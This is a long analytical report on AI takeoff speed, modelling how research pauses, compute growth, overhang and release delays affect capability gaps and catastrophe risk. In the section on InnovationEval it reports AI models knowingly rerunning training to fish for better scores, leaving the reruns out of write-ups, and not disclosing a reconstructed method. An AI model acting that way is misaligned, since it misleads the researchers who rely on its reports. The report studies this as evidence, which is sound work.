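|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Month 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Month 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Month 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Month 15 |

At Greenblatt's speeds, a developer that stopped for a year would be back on the old trend three or four months after it resumed. This matters to anyone who wants to use the year to adapt laws or institutions, because the world could still change faster over the two years than it does now. The delay would still hold back s years of progress compared with going ahead at once. A higher s increases the amount held back, but it also makes the delayed path look less like a slowdown.

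The calculation assumes that the higher speed arrives all at once and stays constant. A feedback loop would more likely start slowly and speed up as the models improve.

### A capability path for the 18 months

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model of the running example's 18-month takeoff period. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. With time t in months, compute K doubles every six months, which is fourfold a year:

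K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Capability then grows at a rate that depends on both the compute and the quality of the AI doing the research:

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × (xK)^0.5

Here x is the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, which is half in this scenario, and the constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent 0.5 is the research elasticity, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The term 10^F represents recursive self-improvement, which makes research with the same compute ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

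The equation has an exact solution. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12. Dividing both sides by 10^F and integrating shows that 1 − 10^(−F) grows in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1. Choosing θ so that F reaches 1 in month 18 gives:

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)]

In month 12, for example, the fraction is 1/1.828. The bracket comes to 0.508, and F is 0.29.

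| Month | Leader | Developer 12 months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | Not yet at Automated Coder | – |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The leader covers 29% of the range in the first 12 months and 90% in the last 12, from month 6 to month 18. At a constant pace, it would cover 67% in any 12 months. About half the range falls in the last three months. When the leader finishes, a developer 12 months behind is at month 6 of 18 and has covered only 10% of the range.

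Research becomes 28 times faster over the period, with better AI multiplying its speed by 10 and more compute by 2.8. Capability rises by about 1.2% of the range per month at the start and 35% per month at the end. From the same starting pace, covering the range would take 30 months if compute grew but AI didn't speed up the research, 32 months if AI sped up the research but compute stayed fixed, and almost seven years with neither.

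In this illustrative scenario, the 18 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the elasticity and the tenfold speed-up as examples. The next table varies the speed-up, which sets the strength of the feedback, and adjusts θ to keep the period at 18 months.

| Speed-up from better AI by month 18 | Share covered in the first year | Share covered in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 77% |
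| 3-fold | 41% | 85% |
| 10-fold | 29% | 90% |
| 30-fold | 22% | 93% |
| 100-fold | 17% | 94% |

The last year covers most of the range in every row, but the share for the first year depends heavily on the assumption.

Unlike METR's time horizons, the index is not a measured scale, and a system at 0.5 is not half as capable as one at 1. Replacing every value with its square root would keep the same endpoints and order of events, but the first year would then cover 54% of the range and the final year 69%. The time lag would still be 12 months.

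### What decides whether the feedback accelerates or fades

In the model, Gan assumes that better AI speeds up research. Outside the model, research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, describe the balance between these two effects with a number called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

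The equation for algorithmic progress in the previous section shows why r matters. There, λ measured how much extra research input helps and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, then doubles the amount of research those chips can do, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

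In this notation r is λ/β. If r is above 1, every improvement helps the next one more than the growing difficulty hinders it, and progress accelerates with no new chips. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. (The ratio of about 0.90 in the previous section measured the response to experimental compute, so it can't simply stand in for r.)

To see what this does to a lost year, suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

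| r | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 7.3 |

Progress in the first year is similar in all three cases, so it would be weak evidence of which case applies. In the second year the difference is fourfold. With r at 1.25, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 31 months, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

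Researchers can't yet say whether r is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. A lot of the probability is above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The data on research effort and its results are also very imperfect.

The calculation of r counts only gains in efficiency, which act like adding more automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI progress also lets AI take over kinds of research task that only humans could do before. Both effects depend on inference compute, the compute that runs finished models. The capacity to run agents has been growing faster than total compute, so compute limits this part of the feedback less than the fourfold growth rate suggests.

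Big gains also don't guarantee that the next ones come sooner. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that developers still need time to build and check each generation of models. If checking takes more work as models improve, even large gains might not compound.

Compute could also hold back a large population of automated researchers, because most ideas in AI need an experiment to test them. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula with equal weights for compute C and research labour L is:

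research output = (½C^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

If automation raises research labour 100-fold while compute stays the same, the result depends almost entirely on σ.

| σ | Research output after 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the main version of their model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. In the other version, which allowed for frontier experiments growing over time, σ was close to zero. The same data therefore support either a rapid acceleration or almost none. The data also come from a period when humans did nearly all the research, and the figures for research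 compute and wages were incomplete.

If σ is low, Greenblatt's estimate would be very hard to reach, and a one-year delay would hold back little more capability than it does when AI progresses at a steady pace.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Current evidence shows that AI speeds up engineering a great deal and research judgment much less. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Claude writes most of the company's code, and with its help the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

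In March the company also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The true figure is probably lower, because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which allows a cleaner comparison over time. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original code is, so Anthropic doesn't claim that real training runs are 52 times as fast.

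Claude has also run a research project from start to finish. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

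To test models' judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of each session, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that the models' judgment improved, but not that Claude generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers.

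OpenAI reports similar progress. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions.

A speed-up in part of the work adds up to less for the whole. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the size of the effect. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by:

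1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work eight times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.3 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would go only five times as fast. To reach Greenblatt's four to five years of progress in one year, the steps that nobody can speed up could take no more than 20–25% of today's research time. Those steps might be human decisions now and large experiments later. Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

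Companies can remove the human part of this bottleneck by delegating more to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, and with enough compute, each session could do up to five times as much work. We can't tell from the public figures how much of the extra work would be useful.

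None of this gives a value for s. METR (2026) considers many of the reported successes hard to turn into a measure of acceleration, partly because companies and researchers are more likely to report successes than failures. The closest thing to a measure is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. That is close to the break-even value of s, but Pistillo and colleagues describe the estimate as applying to well-specified tasks, where AI does best.

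### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested a much harder part of the job with InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that humans published recently (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the first version, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

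OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also made training much slower, so at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

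Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. Researchers therefore had to check everything by hand, which took time that automation is supposed to save.

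Newer models did better but had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even with this advantage, no model fully matched the original result, so carrying out a research idea is still difficult for AI, as is coming up with one.

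InnovationEval is strong evidence against full automation today, though it covers only one invention. It is much weaker evidence against a partial speed-up, as *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues. An AI that turns instructions into working code, monitors experiments and finds bugs can shorten every cycle of a human's research without inventing anything. So Anthropic's engineers could be working several times as fast even though their best model fails Epoch AI's test. Greenblatt's estimate of four or five years starts only when AI does the inventing too.

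### Would friction keep progress closer to a straight line?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are improving the process that builds them but expects the gains to fade. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One of his reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower one error score on its own, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. Public tests tend to be narrow too. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, for example, covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting up to eight days, but every run is part of the same contest to train a small language model faster.

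Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find worthwhile tasks for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300. He expects AI systems to have the same problem managing other agents. Finally, he says humans will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he thinks this friction is minor.

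Anthropic would reply that research rarely depends on flashes of genius, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On that view, AI could speed up research several-fold without ever producing a new paradigm. This is convincing for the next few years of engineering, and Lambert himself expected a huge step in 2026. But several years of progress compressed into one year would probably include at least one change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, so the argument is less convincing there.

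If Lambert is right, a year's delay would hold back roughly the same amount of capability whenever it happened, so the timing of a slowdown would matter much less than it does in Gan's model.

Others expect the shortage to be in data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that take real experience to learn. Much of the knowledge they require exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Such delays could stretch the takeoff by several years.

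Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, already sees a shortage of experts. His company builds training tasks for AI companies. To build tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, it needs experts in attacking AI systems, but there are few to hire. He says rushing the work will "just produce slop".

Davidson answers that AI could learn from less data than it does now. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. He expects that once automated researchers find a better learning algorithm, it will carry over from one field to another. Companies also have plenty of money to spend on the problem and already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

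Recent results favour Davidson a little. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and found that they struggled. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three later models, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten games. But a model can practise a board game as soon as it has the rules, while Reed argues that much of the data on how to do AI research doesn't exist yet.

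Data or other frictions could stretch the takeoff. Gan also ran the scenario with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, which is within the range of the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch. Their medians are 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles are 3.6 to 15.5 years. With 36 months in the formula, the first year covers 6% of the range, the second 15% and the third 79%. A year's lag would then hold back very little at the start of the takeoff, but still most of the range at the end.

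## What happens when research stops but compute keeps growing

If a developer stops research for 12 months while new chips keep arriving, it resumes with much more compute than it had when it stopped and can make up part of the lost time. In the illustrative scenario with an 18-month takeoff period, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by about 5.2 months.

Under this strict pause, no compute goes to making models more capable, including models for internal use. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving external customers. This would be fairly simple to check, and the companies would keep earning money. But the group warns that companies might generate and store training data in advance, and that their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Both kinds of progress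 would shorten the lag further.

### Deriving the catch-up formula

The catch-up formula follows from Gan's equation for the takeoff period:

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × (xK)^0.5

Each level of capability takes a fixed total of research capacity (Gan's name for research compute raised to the power of the research elasticity), because the term 10^F depends only on capability, not the date. A developer can supply that total at any time, with or without a break.

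In the running example, research capacity doubles every 12 months. One unit is the amount of research a full-speed developer supplies in its first 12 months. The developer supplies two units in the second year and four in the third, so by month t it has supplied a total of 2^(t/12) − 1 units. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in month 18, so it takes 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units.

Now suppose the developer stops in month z and resumes δ months later. It forgoes the units it would have supplied in between:

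C = 2^((z + δ)/12) − 2^(z/12)

To reach a capability that would have arrived in month t, it still has to supply the original total, so it must work past month t until it has made up the missing C units. The new arrival month, t′, satisfies:

2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + C

For a 12-month pause at Automated Coder, z is 0 and C is 2 − 1 = 1. At the final milestone, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, and t′ = 12 × log₂(3.83) = 23.2. The missing unit would have taken the whole first year to supply, but it takes 5.2 months after month 18, when the developer has at least eight times its original compute.

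| Capability | Month at full speed | Month with the pause | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.29 | 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.49 | 15 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

The capability gap is still very large for most of this time. In month 18, when the full-speed developer reaches 1, the paused developer is only at 0.23, six months after resuming work. (A developer that stayed exactly 12 months behind would be at 0.10.) The paused developer reaches 0.48 in month 21 and 1 a little over two months later. The same pause therefore delays the last milestone by about five months but leaves the developer three-quarters of the range behind in month 18.

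The strength of recursive self-improvement cancels out of the formula for the final lag. As long as full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, the final lag is 5.2 months whether better AI speeds up research tenfold, a hundredfold or not at all. The capability gap does depend on the size of this speed-up. In month 18, the paused developer would be at 0.45 with no speed-up and at 0.13 with a hundredfold speed-up.

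### How compute growth changes the lag

For other growth rates, let q be the factor by which research capacity grows in a year, which is the yearly growth in compute raised to the power of the elasticity. For a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period:

final lag in months = 12 × log_q(1 + (q − 1)/q^1.5)

| Compute growth per year | Final lag, elasticity 0.5 | Final lag, elasticity 1 |
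|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2-fold | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6.7 months | 4.2 months |
| 4-fold | 5.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 5-fold | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |

Each row keeps the full-speed period at 18 months, so the table shows only the effect of catching up. The elasticity affects the result more than the choice between 2.5-fold and fourfold growth, and is much harder to measure. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, a year's pause would delay the end by less than three months.

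A longer takeoff also leaves more time to catch up. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the same pause delays the end by only 2.0 months. But compute would have to grow 64-fold over those 36 months, which is doubtful given the longer lead times for data centres and chip factories.

### Pausing later in the takeoff

A later pause leaves a longer final lag because the developer gives up more research capacity and has less time to make it up. If the developer stops for a year from month 12, it gives up two units of research capacity instead of one.

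| Pause begins in month | Capability during the pause | Final milestone arrives in month | Final lag in months | Capability in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 27.3 | 9.3 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 0.49 |

A pause just before top-expert-dominating AI would delay that milestone by almost the full 12 months, but the developer would spend the year with a stronger model than if it had paused earlier. A regulator deciding when a pause should start would therefore have to weigh a longer delay to top-expert-dominating AI against having weaker models in use during the pause.

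### Resuming without catching up

The developer catches up only if it again spends half its compute on making models more capable. Gan also considers a "replay", in which the developer resumes with a smaller share and repeats its original path exactly a year late. After 12 months it has four times the compute, so the share that gives it the original amount of research compute is a quarter of one half:

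(1/2 × 1/4) × 4K = 1/2 × K

If the developer resumes this research with one-eighth of its compute, it has as much compute for the work at every stage as it would have had a year earlier without the pause. It reaches every milestone 12 months late and finishes in month 30. The other seven-eighths can serve customers or go to safety research. If it resumed with a quarter of its compute instead, it would finish 8.4 months late.

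The final lag therefore depends heavily on the rules after the pause. To keep the full 12-month lag, a regulator would have to hold the research share at one-eighth for another 18 months and check how the company divides its compute throughout. This is a much longer commitment than a one-year pause, and the company would have a strong reason to try to end it early.

Some versions of the replay also leave customers worse off. In one, the developer uses all of the first year's compute for safety research, then adds whatever compute the replay doesn't need after that. Customers get no service until month 30. Gan calculates that they lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years.

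### Would the chips keep arriving?

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. This assumption produces the whole catch-up effect, and Gan lists it among the limits of the analysis. If compute grew k-fold during a year's pause at the start and fourfold a year afterwards, the developer would need this long to finish after resuming:

months after resuming = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√k)

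The next table applies this formula, and the same equation for capability, to cases in which the growth of compute slows or stops.

| What happens to compute | Final milestone arrives in month | Final lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold a year throughout | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Grows 2.5-fold during the pause, then fourfold a year | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| Doubles during the pause, then grows fourfold a year | 26.4 | 8.4 |
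| Grows fourfold during the pause, stops for the next 12 months, then grows fourfold a year | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Stays level during the pause, then grows fourfold a year | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Halves during the pause, then grows fourfold a year | 34.1 | 16.1 |
| Stays at its original level permanently | 43.7 | 25.7 |

Revenue might hold up at first because the company could sell the compute it no longer used for research. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45% of compute. If they got all of it and the total grew fourfold, the company would have about nine times as much to sell by the end of the year. Some evidence suggests it could find buyers for part of this. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan cites Anthropic's filing to go public, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

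Selling nine times as much of a product that has stopped improving would still be hard, and harder for a company that spends most of its compute on research. Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of a frontier developer that spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. If its chips are split the same way, it would need to sell about 15 times as much by the end of the year. Some hardware might not suit the new work either. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that it can't use well.

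A developer that expected to lose revenue would order fewer chips. According to *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a summary of Amodei's interview with Patel, he argued that a company buying $1 trillion of compute a year could go bankrupt if its forecasts were off by even one year. A compulsory pause could delay revenue by about that long, so the prospect of a pause might reduce orders before it began.

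Companies have cut orders for weaker reasons than a pause. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had slowed or paused some early data centre projects and cancelled equipment orders because of cost, and that Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Google had reportedly cut their GPU orders. These cuts show that companies can cancel orders quickly. But the industry's total spending still rose, so the cuts don't show that a pause would lead companies to cancel most of their orders.

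Cancellations would also take time to reduce the supply of compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times lengthen by around a year with each tenfold increase in compute, so much of the compute that arrives during a surprise pause would probably be under construction already. The shortage would come later, as in the row where compute grows during the pause and then stops growing for a year. The final lag in that row is 9.5 months, even though the company's compute would look normal on the day it resumed research. A pause with a fixed end date would probably cause fewer cancellations than an open-ended one, because the developer would know when it could use the chips.

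A regulator could also cap compute directly. In the same equation, freezing compute for a year while research continues delays the final milestone by 7.1 months, compared with 5.2 months for a year-long research pause while compute grows. The research pause holds back capability far more during the year itself, but the compute freeze leaves the developer with fewer chips in every later month.

The 7.1 months could be too high if researchers can find better algorithms without many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute developing each one took. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each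 year, so a cap would matter more the longer it lasted. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion to compute, which would make a long cap much more effective.

### What extra compute can't replace

Even if every chip arrives, the developer might not catch up as quickly as the formula implies. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple models of a pause. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without it. In the other, they resume at their old speed and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the real outcome to fall between the two. Gan's 5.2-month lag does, but the group's arguments mostly support a longer one.

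One reason is that developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. In Gan's equation, a developer that skips a year and returns with four times the compute can use all of it well from the first day. In practice, it might have to fix problems that it would otherwise have found on smaller runs.

A pause would also interrupt other sources of progress. New models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, and produce data that helps train the next ones. A company that released nothing new for a year could lose staff as well as money. These effects are hard to quantify, and AI Impacts doesn't try to, but they make 5.2 months look more like a lower limit than a central estimate for this scenario.

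### The overhang objection

A compute overhang is compute that developers could quickly use to build more capable models but don't, usually because a rule prevents them. Opponents of a pause argue that it would build up an overhang and make later progress dangerously fast. In the running example, research restarts at twice its original speed. The developer then covers the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9, and by the end its capability is rising by 47% of the range per month instead of 35%.

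Supporters of slowing AI also see a risk in letting compute build up. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. The philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks superintelligence needs far more public consent than it has, says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium could let compute accumulate. It could also leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it ended.

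Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long agreement between the United States and China. The plan would pause software progress from about 2030 while compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the takeoff about five times as fast. By that estimate, the takeoff would be 25 times as fast if the agreement collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could finish in two weeks in the first case and in less than a day in the second.

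A single year produces a much smaller overhang. If ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, the research elasticity is about 0.7. At that value, a year of fourfold compute growth makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is a serious acceleration but far less than 25-fold. As a result, the final lag in the running example falls to 4.0 months. The AI Futures Project is also less worried about overhang from domestic measures, which it expects to be short-lived.

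Overhang could still make a pause less stable as it goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a country that is six months behind the leader when both agree to pause. If the country secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it waited 24 months while compute grew, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader would therefore have less and less time to detect a violation and respond.

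Forethought suggests pausing the growth of hardware instead and letting software improve slowly. This would avoid most of the overhang, and a government could add chips later if the approach failed, but destroying valuable data centres would be very hard. But better software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Forethought also thinks more compute is probably a safer way to gain capability than new algorithms, because developers could use larger models whose written reasoning people can still read. It leans towards starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

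The harm also depends on what would have happened without a pause. If a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff, a large overhang could cause one. If a fast takeoff was already likely and very dangerous, making it somewhat faster would add less risk.

AI Impacts points out that an overhang leads to a sudden jump only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A government could raise the limit gradually instead. Similarly, the developer in the replay has four times the compute when it resumes, but puts no more of it into capability research than it did at the start.

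### Does catching up faster add risk?

Gan finds that faster catch-up can reduce the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the calculation, having a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each step in capability. If the risk of a step doesn't depend on how quickly the developer takes it, moving through the same range of capability faster leaves the training risk unchanged and means fewer months with dangerous models in use.

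Gan adds up risk over time as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe (H = 1.386), far above the medians of 5 to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The scenario also assumes that safety research achieves nothing, so a pause can help only by changing the speed of development. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H while the developer waits, because the first model is not very dangerous. The developer then crosses the later stages faster, which reduces H by 0.201. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

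The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, because the developer then spends the year with a much more dangerous model.

The result also depends on how risk is assumed to vary with speed. Suppose the monthly risk from training stronger models rose with the square of the speed of progress. Each step after an early pause would then carry between 1.35 and 2 times its original risk. Steps account for half of the original H, or 0.693, so the faster catch-up would add at least 0.25. This is more than the pause removes, so the probability of catastrophe would rise. A faster pace could plausibly make each step riskier if people had less time to test each model before building the next. Nobody has measured how risk varies with speed, so Gan's result answers the overhang objection only for people who accept Gan's assumption about it.

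Safety research during the pause could matter much more than the speed of progress afterwards. When Gan assumes that safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, moving the research compute into safety for a year cuts the risk from 75% to 20%, even though the developer resumes with its full research share. A pause at the start followed by a replay cuts the risk to 15%. But the productivity of safety research is also unmeasured, and these results depend heavily on it.

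Whether a one-year slowdown is better early or late depends on how useful stronger models are for safety research. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety and governance. AI Impacts also thinks time is more valuable near the end, when researchers can see what powerful models look like. In Gan's main scenario, pausing early is better because knowledge gained at the start makes every later step safer, and waiting with a weak model is fairly safe. The best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at once, so Gan's figures only weakly support it.

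## Delaying public release only

If a developer delays every public release by a year but keeps training new models and using them itself, its own progress hardly slows. In the illustrative scenario, it still reaches top-expert-dominating AI in about month 18. In that month, the public is using the model the developer had in month 6.

### How wide the gap becomes

With a release delay of d months, the internal-public gap in month t is:

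gap = F(t) − F(t − d)

For a 12-month delay, the gap is 0.29 of the range in month 12, when the public first gets Automated Coder. By month 18 it triples to 0.90, although the delay stays the same. The next table also applies the formula to shorter delays.

| Release delay | Gap in month 12 | Gap in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 6 months | 0.20 | 0.71 |
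| 12 months | 0.29 | 0.90 |

A one-month delay leaves almost as large a gap in month 18 as a 12-month delay leaves in month 12. To keep the gap below a tenth of the range, a regulator could accept a delay of two and a half months in month 12, but only about ten days in month 18. All the recent delays in the next table lasted longer than ten days.

### Five real delays

| Model | Start of the delay | Public access | Length | What continued meanwhile |
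|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of main training | March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI's research and internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, start of internal use | 9 June 2026, through a newer model with safeguards | 3.5 months | Anthropic's research and internal use, and partners' use from April |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026, export controls | 1 July 2026 | 19 days | Development of later models |
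| GPT-5.6 | About 26 June 2026, partners only | 9 July 2026 | About 2 weeks | OpenAI's research and internal use, and approved partners' use |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026, in testing | Soon after 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks | Smaller training runs and some internal use |

The lengths of these delays are not strictly comparable, because those for GPT-4 and Mythos are counted from when the developer had a working model, and those for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from when a restriction began.

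Among general-purpose models, GPT-4 was held back longest. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that it was available internally for six months before release. They also found that OpenAI kept Voice Engine, a more specialised model that imitates a person's voice, for over a year. OpenAI finished it in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. Neither delay did much to widen the gap in research ability, because the models of that time could do little AI research.

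Mythos was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. Anthropic's research staff were already reporting large productivity gains from it in March 2026, weeks before the company announced it. Partners got access in April through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

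The model released to the public in June was a newer one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking.

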